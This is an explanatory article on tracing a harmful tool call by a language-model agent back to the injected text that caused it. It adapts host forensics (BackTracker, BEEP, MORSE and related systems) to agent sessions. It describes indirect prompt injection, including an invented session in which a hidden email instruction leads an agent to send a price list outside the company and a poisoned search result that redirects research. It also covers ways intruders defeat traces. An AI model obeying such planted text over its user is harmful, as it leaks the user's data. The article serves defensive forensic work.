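# Backward intrusion tracing and provenance graphs for language-model agents

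## Tracing a harmful tool call back to the text that caused it

Backward intrusion tracing is a computer forensics method. An investigator starts from a visible sign of damage, such as a program that nobody installed, and uses a record of which processes and files affected which others to work backward in time to where the attacker got in. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed the method in the early 2000s for web servers and other ordinary machines.

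Investigators face a newer version of the same problem with language-model agents. An agent is a language model that can act on a user's behalf, for example by reading mail, opening web pages, editing files and sending messages. An attacker can cause a harmful action without ever touching the machine, by sending an email with a sentence that the agent reads and follows. The investigator then has to trace the action back to that sentence.

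### The loop inside an agent session

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and returns the results. An agent session is one run in which the model calls tools in a loop to carry out a user's request.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request, with named arguments, for the harness to do something such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

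According to Bolin's account, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page that the agent read early on is still part of the model's input many steps later. That input is called the context window. Strictly, the term means the largest number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle at once, including its own output, but people also use it for all the text that the model receives when it produces its next step, which is the sense an investigator needs. When that text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the conversation so far.

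*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same description in symbols, as the basis for NeuroTaint, a tool that audits agent logs after the fact. A session is a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, … sₙ. Each step is a triple, sᵢ = ⟨toolᵢ, argsᵢ, resultᵢ⟩, containing the tool, the arguments the model supplied and the value the tool returned. The context at step i, written Γᵢ, is everything before that step joined end to end, including any reasoning text the model wrote.

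Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for running agents, uses "session" in a second sense, to mean the append-only log of everything that happened in a run. It stresses that this log differs from the context window, because the harness may remove old material from the model's view while the log keeps it. An investigator wants the full log and a way to tell which parts of it the model could still see at a given step.

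### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that an agent retrieves, which the agent then follows as if its user had given it. The user is innocent, unlike in a direct injection, where the user is the attacker. The attacker may have no access to the agent except by sending an email or publishing a page. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an external source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of what that source supplies. On this account, the result is an attack because the planted text steers the agent even though whoever wrote it has no authority to do so.

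Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They note that people at the time assumed prompts came directly from users. They planted prompts in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed that the attack worked on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on their own test applications. Retrieved text could change what the application did and control whether and how it called other programs.

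The weakness arises because the loop combines the user's request, tool results and the attacker's text into one input for the model. Codex gives each item of the initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should have. These roles guide the model but are much weaker than a barrier. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

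In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) collected planted instructions from web pages and server responses and found about 70% in parts that a browser does not display, such as comments, headers and metadata. Page authors had also disguised many of the nominally visible ones with rendering tricks, so a person looking at the same page as the agent would usually have noticed nothing. The collection includes attempts to manipulate reputations, but also notices meant to protect content from AI systems and traps for detecting bots. It does not measure how many attacks succeeded.

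### A session with five tool calls

The running example is an invented session. A user asks an agent to compare this week's supplier emails with the company's price list and save a summary note. The agent makes five tool calls.

| Call | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the inbox | Emails E1, E2 and E3; E2 hides an instruction to send the price list to an outside address |
| 2 | Fetches a web page from a link in E1 | Page P |
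| 3 | Reads the internal price list | File F |
| 4 | Saves the summary | Note N |
| 5 | Emails the price list to the outside address | The price list leaves the company |

Calls 1 to 4 look like the job the user wanted done. The user never asked for call 5, which is the event somebody notices.

### What a list of calls leaves out

Even if the harness logs all five calls correctly, the log will not explain the last one. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tool log can establish which argument the agent submitted and which result came back, and uses a small case to show how little can be concluded from that. An agent in a simulated bank reads a file containing a bill, and its next call sends money to the account number on the bill. The agent quite possibly took the number from the bill, but the log does not include the user's original request,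 so a reader cannot rule out that the user had typed the number as well.

Even when a value occurs in only one earlier record, matching the two strings does not show that the record influenced the model. Yun and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether a record influenced the model internally. Their method checks only where a value occurs and which record the agent cited. The agent's own explanation does not establish influence either, because it shows only what the agent wrote about its action.

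Influence can also leave very little to match. Cai and colleagues separate explicit propagation, where pieces of the untrusted text turn up in a later call, perhaps reworded, from implicit propagation, where the text controls a decision without appearing in the outcome. In their illustration an agent normally searches the web and passes what it finds to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result announces a new "compliance" procedure, and the agent posts its research to the attacker's server instead. The material it sends is its own, and the attacker's contribution was the choice of tool. (The illustration is less pure than Cai and colleagues suggest, because the attacker's web address does appear both in the search result and in the call. An investigator would have that much to go on.)

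The five entries of the running example fit more than one history. The model may have followed the instruction in E2. Page P may have contained a similar instruction with the same address, which the model followed instead, or the two texts together may have caused the harmful call when neither would have caused it alone. The instruction in E2 is a good candidate for the cause, but all three histories would produce the same list of calls.

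Investigators of ordinary break-ins faced a similar problem. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) observed that logs were incomplete, that most sources of information mixed the intruder's actions with those of legitimate users, and that investigators still worked out the sequence of events largely by hand. The mixing is worse in an agent session. An intruder's command shell runs as a separate process, but in the example the same model issues the four useful calls and the harmful one in a single loop, on behalf of the same user.

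### Detection points, entry points and the graph between them

King and Chen addressed this problem by logging events in a form that shows how one thing could have affected another, then using a tool, BackTracker, to trace the log backward. Their terms apply to agents with small changes. The detection point is the event or object that first shows that something went wrong, and tracing starts there. On a computer, it might be a modified file or a process behaving strangely. In the example, it is call 5. The entry point is where the attacker's influence first came in, and the goal of tracing is to find it.

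The provenance graph lies between the two. Its nodes are events and objects, and its edges record which could have affected which. *Minos* (2026), a system for tracing attacks on computers, builds its graph in the standard way, from the audit log of the operating system's kernel. Its nodes are system entities such as processes and files, and its edges are interactions between them. For agents, the nodes have to be different. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses the user's prompt and every tool call as nodes, and draws an edge from one call to another when the first supplied a value for one of the second's arguments. With one node per call, E1, E2 and E3 would share a node, because call 1 returned all of them, and no search of the graph could tell them apart.

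The word "could" in the definition matters because an edge on a host graph usually means that a process read a file, whether or not the contents affected what the process did next. When such edges accumulate until nearly everything seems to depend on everything else, investigators call this dependency explosion.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this young field, distinguishes a trace from provenance in much the same way. A trace is the collection of recorded items, such as prompts, documents, calls and outputs, and provenance adds typed relations among them. The survey also separates influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. An investigator of call 5 is looking for what influenced the call, regardless of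 whether E2 gave the agent a good reason to send the price list.

An investigator can trace a provenance graph backward from a detection point to everything that could have affected it, or forward from an entry point to everything it could have affected. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, by King, Mao and colleagues, gives an example where forward tracing is useful. An attacker replaces the standard program that lists files with a version that also sends users' private files to a collection site. Once someone notices the replacement, tracing forward from it shows whose files leaked, so the administrator can warn those people. Both directions use the same log. In the agent example, an investigator would trace backward from call 5 to look for the text that caused the email, then forward from that text to note N, which somebody may be about to rely on.

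A second set of terms comes from taint analysis, a technique for following untrusted data through a program, which Cai and colleagues adapt to agents. A source is a tool whose result an outsider may control, such as one that reads email or searches the web. A sink is a tool whose use can do harm, such as one that sends email or runs code. A taint label is a mark on a piece of data that records which untrusted source may have influenced it. In NeuroTaint, the label identifies the source event and has a confidence score between 0 and 1. When the agent turns one piece of text into another, the auditor tries to copy the label to the new text.

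"Source" and "sink" are labels for tools that an administrator can assign before anything has gone wrong, whereas entry and detection points are identified for a particular incident. A tool that reads the inbox is always a source, because anyone can write to an inbox. Most of what comes through a source is harmless, and most uses of a sink are what the user wanted.

These agent-side definitions are recent and may well change. Wang and colleagues list *Agent-Sentry* and the NeuroTaint paper among the works that had not yet passed peer review, and they advise readers to put less weight on conclusions about this area than on those about better-established related areas.

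### The two questions about call 5

An investigator who opens the example's log finds seven items before call 5: the user's request, emails E1, E2 and E3, page P, file F and note N. The investigator needs to determine which of these could have influenced the call and which actually did.

Host forensics has long dealt with the problem of finding what could have influenced an event, and the same approach works for a tool call. It involves recording the right events, building a graph from them, and searching it backward from the call. King and Chen claimed only that BackTracker identifies chains of events that could have led to the damage. The administrator then focuses the investigation on those chains.

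It is harder to determine what influenced the call for an agent than for a web server, because the agent's decision took place inside the model. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes almost exactly this situation to explain why agents need better audit trails. An instruction in a retrieved document passes through several steps of reasoning before it triggers a harmful call, and investigators must establish which retrieved content influenced each action. In an ordinary program, an analyst can point to the line of code where the decision was made, but a model's branching, as Cai and colleagues write, happens invisibly in the weights of the network. They therefore ask a question that an investigator can test from outside the model. For call 5, the question is whether the agent would still have sent that email if E2 had not been in the inbox.

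## How BackTracker traces an intrusion on a computer

BackTracker, a tool King and Chen presented in 2003, has two parts. EventLogger runs all the time and records events in which one object on the computer could have affected another. After someone notices a break-in, GraphGen reads the log and draws the part of the provenance graph that leads to the detection point.

King and Chen chose to record activity at the level of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs and so on. A web server's own log is easy to read, but it contains nothing about the programs that an attacker brings in, and an attacker with enough privileges can turn it off. Attackers can also hide the contents of their network traffic by encrypting it. A record of every machine instruction would be complete, but an administrator would struggle to make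 sense of it quickly.

Logging at the operating-system level also slows the computer less than tracking individual instructions. King (2006), in *Analyzing Intrusions Using Operating System Level Information Flow*, put the slowdown at 9% in his worst case for logging, against 2,500% for instruction-level tracking. However, the log does not show what a program did with a file after reading it. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, notes that this kind of analysis therefore produces more false dependencies than taint analysis.

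### Objects, events and time intervals

BackTracker's graph contains three kinds of object. A process is a running program, which BackTracker follows from its creation until it exits. A file is a set of contents together with attributes such as the owner and the time of the last change. BackTracker identifies a file by the internal number that Unix gives it, so an intruder cannot evade the trace by renaming the file. A filename is the directory entry that connects a name to a file. It is a separate object because an intruder can make the system use old passwords by swapping the names of the current password file and its backup, without changing the contents of either file.

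An event creates a dependency, drawn as an edge from a source object to a sink object. Here "source" and "sink" mean the start and end of an edge, not kinds of tool. The edge follows the direction of influence, so when a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process.

- **Process and process:** one process creates another, shares memory with it or sends it a signal.
- **Process and file:** a process writes a file, or reads or executes one. Receiving data from the network counts as reading a file.
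- **Process and filename:** a process creates, deletes or renames a file. Any call that mentions a filename also makes the process depend on that name, because the result of the call depends on whether the name exists.

Each edge has a time interval, measured with a counter that goes up as events occur. The interval normally starts when a program makes a system call and ends when the call returns. When a parent and child process share memory, the logger cannot practically record every access, so BackTracker assumes that either process could have affected the other from the child's creation until one of them exits or loads a different program. This cautious assumption will sometimes connect processes that never exchanged anything.

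### How GraphGen searches the log

GraphGen starts with a graph that contains only the detection point, then reads the log from the last event to the first. Every object in the graph has a time threshold, the latest time at which an event could affect that object and still matter to the investigation. The detection point's threshold is the earliest time at which the administrator knows the object was in a bad state.

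When GraphGen reaches an event that affected an object in the graph before that object's threshold, it adds the event's source object and an edge from the source to the affected object. The new source object's threshold is the time of the event, because anything that happened to the source later could not have affected the other object through that event.

King and Chen illustrate this with a log of nine events. An administrator knows that file X has the wrong contents at time 10, so GraphGen starts with X and a threshold of 10.

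| Time | Event | What GraphGen does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Process A creates process D | Ignores it, because D is not in the graph |
| 7 | Process C reads file 2 | Ignores it, because C is not in the graph yet |
| 6 | Process C writes file X | Adds C with threshold 6 |
| 5 | Process C reads file 1 | Adds file 1 with threshold 5 |
| 4 | Process A creates process C | Adds A with threshold 4 |
| 3 | Process A reads file 0 | Adds file 0 with threshold 3 |
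| 2 | Process B writes file 2 | Ignores it, because file 2 is not in the graph |
| 1 | Process B writes file 1 | Adds B with threshold 1 |
| 0 | Process A creates process B | Adds an edge from A to B |

The finished graph has six of the eight objects and six of the nine events. File 2 is left out because C read it at time 7, after writing X. Without the times, file 2 would also look like a possible cause, since B wrote it, C read it and C wrote X. File 1 stays in the graph because C read it at time 5, although the log does not show whether C used what it read.

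GraphGen uses a slightly longer rule for events that last for a while. Suppose object O is in the graph with threshold *t*, and an event from P to O lasted from time *x* to time *y*. GraphGen adds P if the event began before O's threshold (*x* < *t*). P's threshold is then the smaller of *t* and *y*, because influence after *t* came too late to matter and the event ended at *y*. If B had been writing to file 1 from time 1 to time 7 in the example, B would enter the graph with a threshold of 5, when C read the file.

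Researchers still use this rule in much the same form. In *Enabling Efficient Attack Investigation via Human-in-the-Loop Security Analysis* (2022), an earlier event e₁ from u₁ to v₁ and a later event e₂ from u₂ to v₂ are causally dependent if v₁ = u₂ and e₁ started before e₂ ended. *vCause* (2026), a system for auditing computers from the cloud, handles time by giving each version of an object its own node, and it starts its search from the latest version that existed at the time of interest.

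### Affecting an object and controlling it

The search finds everything that could have affected the detection point by the time of detection, which is more than an investigator wants. *Minos* defines the goal as the smallest graph of events that are both causal ancestors of the alert and relevant to the attack. GraphGen has no direct test of relevance, so King and Chen approximated one, partly by choosing which events to track.

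An object can affect another without controlling it. An event is high-control if an attacker can easily use its effect to accomplish a task, for example by changing a file's contents or creating a process. Low-control events include changing the time at which a file was last accessed and creating a new name in a directory. Low-control events also produce a lot of clutter. If BackTracker recorded a dependency whenever a process listed a directory, a process that listed /tmp, the shared folder for temporary files, would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a name there.

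BackTracker's prototype focuses on high-control events such as creating processes, sharing memory, reading and writing files, and receiving network data. King and Chen had partly implemented tracking for filename changes and file attributes, but their published results do not include it.

They argue that an attacker gains little from this omission. An existing program does not normally install a backdoor because a new name has appeared in /tmp. If one does, it has a bug, and the trace will still lead from the backdoor to the buggy program. An attacker could instead write a new program that waits for the name to appear, but putting that program on the machine and running it are both high-control events. In the small example, if BackTracker had ignored C's reading of file 1 and B had created C, the trace would still reach B through the creation of C.

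The part about existing programs would not apply well to language-model agents. When an agent lists a folder, the filenames enter its context window as text, and a filename can contain an instruction, so creating a name in a directory could be a high-control event.

### Filters that can break a chain and filters that cannot

A graph of high-control events may still be too large to read, so GraphGen offers five ways to reduce it. Two of them can remove a link that the attack depended on.

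The first of the risky filters ignores particular objects. On Linux, each login reads and writes a file that lists current sessions, so every session appears to depend on all earlier ones. The bash shell causes the same problem because it reads a history file when it starts and writes to it when it exits. King and Chen regard these as true dependencies, but suggest leaving them out at first and restoring them if the graph has too little information to explain the intrusion. The administrator can also ignore whole types of event, such as any low-control events in the log. If the attacker used an ignored object or event, the trace may stop before it reaches the entry point. King and Chen recommend these filters only where they remove much noise at little risk.

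Hiding files that processes only read during the logged period is safer, because the attacker cannot have changed those files in that period and the processes that read them remain in the graph. An attacker may have changed a file before the log begins, in which case the administrator has to analyze an earlier period as well.

GraphGen can also hide helper processes, which take input only from their parent process and read-only files, perform a simple task and return the result. For example, bash may run a small program called id at startup to look up the user's name. An attacker could have influenced a helper only through its parent, which stays in the graph.

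The remaining method traces back from several detection points and keeps only what the graphs share. King and Chen expect the shared part to contain the early stages of the attack, which are the most useful for finding the entry point. This works only if the detection points belong to the same intrusion. If two attackers broke in separately, the shared part may contain little beyond the processes that start the operating system and its services.

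GraphGen applies the filters while it builds the graph. Filtering afterwards would leave behind objects that were connected to the detection point only through something the filters had removed. King and Chen expected administrators to run GraphGen several times, starting with a short stretch of log and many filters, then using a longer stretch and fewer filters if necessary.

### Three real attacks and one staged attack

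To test BackTracker on real intruders, King and Chen set up a honeypot, a vulnerable machine left for strangers to attack. They analysed three of the attacks, which they named after programs involved in them, and staged a more complicated one themselves. The counts below list objects, then events, and repeated events between the same source and sink count once.

| | bind | ptrace | openssl-too | Staged attack |
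|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 24 hours | Same log as bind | 61 hours | 24 hours |
| Full log | 155,344 / 1,204,166 | Same log as bind | 77,334 / 382,955 | 2,187,963 / 55,894,869 |
| Graph before filtering | 5,281 / 9,825 | 552 / 2,635 | 495 / 2,414 | 717 / 3,387 |
| Graph after filtering | 24 / 28 | 20 / 25 | 28 / 41 | 56 / 81 |

In the bind attack, the researchers noticed that someone had modified the machine's login program. The graph led back to a file called bind, which an attacker had downloaded after breaking in through the web server. The attacker had not run the file, but one of the researchers had found it suspicious and run it out of curiosity. It replaced several system programs, including the login program. GraphGen followed the chain of events across both the attacker's session and the researcher's.

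The backward search reduced the bind log to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to inspect by hand. Hiding read-only files, which cannot break a chain within the log, cut the graph by about nine-tenths, to 575 objects and 1,014 events. GraphGen then ignored four files and hid the helper processes, reducing the graph to 24 objects and 28 events. Much of the noise at this stage came from a researcher who had logged in repeatedly to look for intruders.

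The ptrace attacker broke in through the same web server on the same day. King and Chen obtained a separate graph of that attack from the same log by changing the detection point from the login program to the ptrace process.

During the staged attack, the researchers kept the machine busy by running a web-server benchmark and repeatedly compiling the Linux kernel. They entered through the web server, used a flaw in the mail program sendmail to gain full privileges, and added a new privileged user to the password files. Later they logged in as that user and changed a configuration file, which was the detection point. GraphGen separated these steps from the legitimate work. When the researchers also filtered out pipes (channels that carry data between processes), the graph shrank from 56 objects and 81 events to 36 objects and 49 events.

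These results are encouraging but come from a small test. King and Chen say they chose the filters while examining the bind graph and then used them for every attack, so the other attacks test the filters more fairly than the bind attack does. They judged the graphs by whether an administrator could follow the attack from the entry point to the detection point, and did not report how many attack steps the graphs missed. In each case the trace led to the web server, but an administrator would still have to work out which flaw in the server let the attacker in.

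On the busy machine, logging added 9% to the running time and produced 1.2 GB of compressed log a day. The measured overhead during the real attacks was 0% because the machine was idle for long periods. King and Chen obtained these figures by replaying recorded runs with and without EventLogger, because they could not have real attackers repeat an attack. The 9% excludes the overhead of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) in which they ran the system. That overhead was 14–35% for kernel-heavy work. They also built a version of EventLogger that runs without a virtual machine.

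At first, searching the log took three hours for the staged attack, mostly because GraphGen had to scan irrelevant events. King and Chen then put the log in a database so GraphGen could look up only the events that affected objects already in the graph. This cut the time to 26 seconds.

### How an intruder can defeat the trace

King and Chen described several ways to defeat BackTracker, including attacking a layer that the logger depends on. An intruder who changes the kernel can make a harmless-looking system call create a process or alter a file, which makes the log misleading. The virtual machine protects the log from tampering, but an intruder who controls the operating system inside it can do anything there without BackTracker recording it.

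*vCause*, a newer system, checks that an analysis started from the right node and that the nodes and edges it returned are intact. Such a check can reveal that someone has altered the graph, but it would not detect false events that a compromised kernel supplied.

An intruder can also break the chain by carrying out one step entirely through events that BackTracker does not track. King and Chen thought this would be relatively difficult, for the reasons they gave about low-control events.

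A stolen password is harder to trace. Suppose an intruder steals a password during one break-in, sends it to another computer and uses it to log in a week later. BackTracker can trace damage in the second session back to the login, but no recorded event connects the login with the theft. In the staged attack, the intruders instead created a new account, which left an edge through the password files that GraphGen could follow. The trace from the second session is still useful because it ends at a login that the account's owner can deny making. If the administrator finds other damage from the first session, they can start a second trace there.

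Intruders can also implicate innocent processes by reading files those processes wrote, which adds the processes to the graph. In the worst case, an intruder reads every recently written file before doing the damage and implicates every process that wrote one. If a process reads too many files, GraphGen could ignore those reads and follow the chain of parent processes instead. King and Chen expected attackers to respond with subtler methods. An intruder might also spread the attack over a long period, which leaves more log data to store and search.

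BackTracker's designers were less worried about intruders who try to hide an attack among many actions of their own. Those actions would make the later part of the graph huge, but they would not hide the initial break-in, and they would make the intruder easier to notice.

### Why forward tracing grows faster

For forward tracing, GraphGen reads the log from the earliest event to the latest and adds an object when something already in the graph could have affected it after the relevant threshold. King and Chen expected these graphs to grow too large more easily than those from backward tracing. An intruder can make every file on the system look contaminated by touching them all, but contamination can also appear to spread widely without that effort. If the intruder changes the password file, everyone who logs in afterwards depends on it, and so do all the files those users modify.

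King gives two further reasons for tracing backward. A process has exactly one parent but may have any number of children, so following process creation backward is much more selective than following it forward. Filtering is also more likely to remove useful information from a forward trace. An investigator who wants to know how an attacker got in can filter out many objects as long as the exploited program stays in the graph, but each object removed may hide part of what the attacker did afterwards.

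An attack on an unpatched Windows XP honeypot in April 2005 shows how backward and forward tracing differ. Tracing back from a worm called mslaugh gave a short chain to svchost.exe, a Windows program that runs system services. Tracing forward from svchost.exe revealed a second copy of the worm and the settings that would restart both copies whenever Windows started. But the forward graph also included a legitimate Windows management program and malware from a separate attack, because the same svchost.exe process had started them too.

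But the single-parent advantage applies only to process creation. A process can read any number of files and messages, and each one adds an edge to a backward graph. King and colleagues encountered this problem with email programs, which stay open for a long time and read many messages. BackTracker has to treat every message the program has read as a possible cause of everything it did afterwards. To trace an email virus, King and colleagues modified the mail program to report which message the user was viewing, and assumed that this message had caused whatever the program did next. Later researchers looked for more general ways to divide a long-running process into execution units that each handle one input. The agent in the running example poses the same problem as the unmodified mail program, since it had read E1, E2 and E3 before it sent the price list.

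## Why host graphs grow too large and how investigators shrink them

The mail program's problem affects any long-running process, because BackTracker assumes that everything a process writes or sends depends on everything it read or received earlier. This rule is fairly accurate for a program that does one job and exits. But a browser may stay open for days and handle thousands of unrelated inputs, and each file it saves then appears to depend on every input that came before it. Most of these edges are false dependencies, meaning that no real influence took place. Their buildup is called dependency explosion.

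### A download with 225 possible sources

Lee, Zhang and Xu give an example in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. A user keeps the mail program pine and the Firefox browser open. Over 29 minutes he visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails, including a phishing message. He clicks its link, and Firefox downloads a backdoor, which then runs. An administrator later notices a strange process and traces it backward.

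The trace soon reaches Firefox, but the graph shows 225 network connections into the browser, only one of which delivered the malware. The trace also leads from Firefox back to the email client pine, but the administrator can't tell which email contained the link.

Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have given the wrong answer. Firefox passes file writes to a separate thread, which may carry them out later. The closest connection went to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the malicious visit and the file write. An earlier system, Taser, divides a process's history at each read from the network. It removed more than half the edges, but it also removed the path to the phishing email.

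| Method | Processes | Files | Communication channels | Edges | Does the trace reach the phishing email? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system-call log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 | Yes |
| Dividing at each network read | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 | No |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 | Yes |

### Splitting a process into execution units

Lee and colleagues, who developed BEEP, examined 94 long-running Linux programs and found that all were built around event-handling loops. Each loop waits for an event, such as a request or a key press, handles it and starts again. BEEP treats each pass through a loop as an execution unit. It still assumes that an output depends on every earlier input in the same unit, but a unit usually handles only one input.

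BEEP finds these loops without the program's source code. It monitors a few training runs and keeps loops that are at most two levels deep and make system calls for input or output. BEEP keeps nine of Firefox's 25,564 loops. It then modifies the program to record the start of each pass in the system log.

A single task can involve several units. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and another thread takes it out and answers the request. BEEP has to link these two units, or the trace will stop at the queue. However, almost every unit also uses some shared memory, such as the buffer where Apache collects log messages, and linking units through that buffer would bring back the dependency explosion.

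BEEP therefore looks for memory instructions that use a different object in each pass through a loop, where that object also carries data into another unit. Apache's queue entries meet this test, but its log buffer does not. In Firefox, 671 instructions could link units. The test reduced them to 12, and BEEP had to monitor only two of those because the rest were redundant.

In a broader test, Lee and colleagues recorded a volunteer's laptop for 24 hours and traced backward from 100 randomly chosen files. The graphs averaged 67 edges with BEEP and 786 with the ordinary log. During that time, a colleague broke into the machine and edited the bash history file to hide his commands. Tracing backward worked well with either log, because no long-running process lay on the path. Tracing forward with the ordinary log linked 348 processes and 512 files to the attack, because every later shell session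 had read the edited history. BEEP's graph had four processes and one file. Ignoring the history file, as BackTracker's filters allow, would have hidden the attacker's edit.

BEEP adds less than 1.4% to running time in Lee and colleagues' tests, but that figure excludes the slowdown from the Linux audit system it relies on. Ma, Zhang and Xu measured that slowdown at up to 43% in *ProTracer*. They also found BEEP produced about a gigabyte of logs a day.

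ProTracer keeps BEEP's units but writes fewer log entries for them. When a unit reads a file or receives network data, ProTracer adds the source to a set of labels attached to that unit, without writing a log entry. It writes an entry with those labels only when the unit changes a file or sends data out. If the program soon deletes a temporary file, ProTracer can drop that file's entry too. In a worked example with a browser and a PDF reader, 15 events leave two log entries.

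Ma and colleagues simulated a day's work by five users. ProTracer produced an average of about 13 MB of log per user, 1.28% of BEEP's total, and slowed servers by less than 7%. Its logs are smaller because it stores less about each unit. ProTracer relies on BEEP's method to divide programs into units, so if that method divides a program in the wrong places, ProTracer's units are wrong too.

### Units that match what the user was doing

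One pass through a loop may not correspond to one task. The file-sharing program Transmission goes through its main loop once a second, so one download can spread over thousands of units. *MPI*, by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, lets a developer mark the data structures in a program's source code that represent tasks, such as a browser tab or a file download. The compiler then adds code that reports when the program switches tasks. A developer can mark several kinds of task, so an investigator can divide the same Firefox session by tab or by website.

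MPI also avoids the training runs that BEEP needs. Lee and colleagues had tested smaller training sets on five programs and concluded that coverage made little difference. But when Ma and colleagues trained on Firefox without using the "go back" button, a later trace broke at a page where the user had gone back repeatedly. BEEP's three designers also co-wrote the MPI paper, which makes this criticism more persuasive.

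MPI identified the root cause of all 13 attacks taken from earlier research and created a quarter as many units as the loop-based systems. The graphs shrank much less, to 92% of the nodes and 83% of the edges on average, because the older systems already produced small graphs for these attacks.

The benefit was greater in a case where an administrator had accidentally exposed classified files on a file server and wanted to know who had taken them. BEEP treated each command as a unit, so its graph had 962 nodes. Grouping commands by connection reduced the graph to 224 nodes, and grouping them by user reduced it to 78.

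Larger units also group more inputs together. If a tab shows several sites before a download, dividing Firefox by tab leaves all of them as possible sources, so the investigator may need to divide it by site as well. MPI also requires source code and someone to mark it, which took minutes to hours per program with help from a tool that suggests which data structures to mark. Firefox needed 36 marks for about eight million lines of code.

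### When a compromised program forges its own boundaries

If a program reports its own units, an intruder who has exploited it can make it report them falsely to mislead an investigator. Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues show how in *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks* and call this a repartitioning attack.

In one form of the attack, the compromised program produces events that look like the end of a unit, so the intruder's later actions appear in a new unit with no link to the original request. In another, the first request changes the program's memory but otherwise finishes normally. The damage happens later, while the program is serving someone else, so the trace ends at an innocent user's address.

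These attacks work because the logging system accepts the program's own description of its internal state. Protecting the log against later changes does not help, because the events are already false when the logger records them. Lee and colleagues had considered a user who sends fake reports to BEEP from a separate program, which BEEP can detect because each report carries a process number. That check fails when an intruder takes control of the real program and sends false reports from it.

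Yagemann and colleagues propose MARSARA, a system that checks the reports against a second record. Many processors can record the path a program takes through its code, and a kernel driver can collect that record outside the program's control. MARSARA compares the recorded path with those developers observed when they first worked out where the units begin and end. If the program reports a boundary after taking an unfamiliar path, MARSARA ignores the boundary and leaves the events together.

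This makes the graph larger but keeps the path to the attacker. In tests on 14 programs, MARSARA preserved the full history of every attack and brought back at most 2.82% of the false dependencies. It added an average overhead of 8.7% to ordinary auditing. MARSARA still relies on an uncompromised kernel.

### Letting suspicion fade

Companies often run software that nobody has modified to report units. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, by Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, therefore uses ordinary system-call logs and changes how taint labels spread through them. Its system, MORSE, gives the data in every process and file an integrity score between 0 and 1, and treats scores below 0.5 as suspicious. Data from the internet starts with a low score. Under the usual rule, a process that reads such data takes on the low score and passes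 it to everything it writes.

MORSE relaxes this rule for processes it classifies as benign. The first change, tag attenuation, adds 0.2 to the score when a benign process writes a file. Suppose a program reads a file with a score of 0 and writes one with a score of 0.2. A second program reads that file and writes one with 0.4, and a third does the same and writes one with 0.6, which no longer counts as suspicious. To attack through this chain, an attacker would need a file that takes over the first program and makes it write a file that takes over the second, and so on. Hossain and colleagues consider a chain of three such exploits extremely unlikely.

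The second change, tag decay, raises the score of a benign process over time towards a resting value of 0.75. If *v*₀ is the score after a suspicious read and *T* is the resting value, the score after *n* periods is

*vₙ = v₀dⁿ + (1 − dⁿ)T*

where *d* is a number below 1 that sets the speed. With the chosen settings, the gap to the resting value halves every quarter of a second. A process that read something with a score of 0 therefore stops being suspicious after about 0.4 seconds. Hossain and colleagues justify this by saying that an exploit usually succeeds or fails within 50 to 200 milliseconds.

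MORSE does not relax the rule for a process that has run suspicious code or that MORSE has linked to several alarms. A benign program started by a suspicious one gets intermediate treatment, with slower decay and a resting value of 0.45, so its own score always stays below the threshold.

Hossain and colleagues tested MORSE on data from two exercises in which an independent team attacked Linux and FreeBSD machines for DARPA, the US defence research agency. MORSE reduced the number of alarms by a factor of 11.4 on average. This figure counts all alarms, but nearly all were false. In one exercise, only 126 of the original 1.69 million alarms were real. Cutting that total tenfold still leaves more than 100,000 alarms, which MORSE then groups and ranks.

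The attack graphs shrank by a factor of 35 on average without losing any relevant nodes. One graph still had about 2,000 nodes because it covered everything a compromised login server did until the end of the recording. It would have had 20 nodes if an analyst had drawn it within ten minutes of the attack.

When Hossain and colleagues raised the attenuation step above 0.2, MORSE began to miss real attacks. An intruder could also try to wait out the decay, or have existing backup jobs copy a file until its score rises. Hossain and colleagues think finding a suitable chain of such jobs would be hard. The delayed form of the repartitioning attack seems to me more serious than they allow, because the harmful action comes well after the input that caused it.

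Decay would be a poor fit for an agent session because a planted sentence can stay in the context window for many steps before the model acts on it.

### Ranking edges by rarity or relevance

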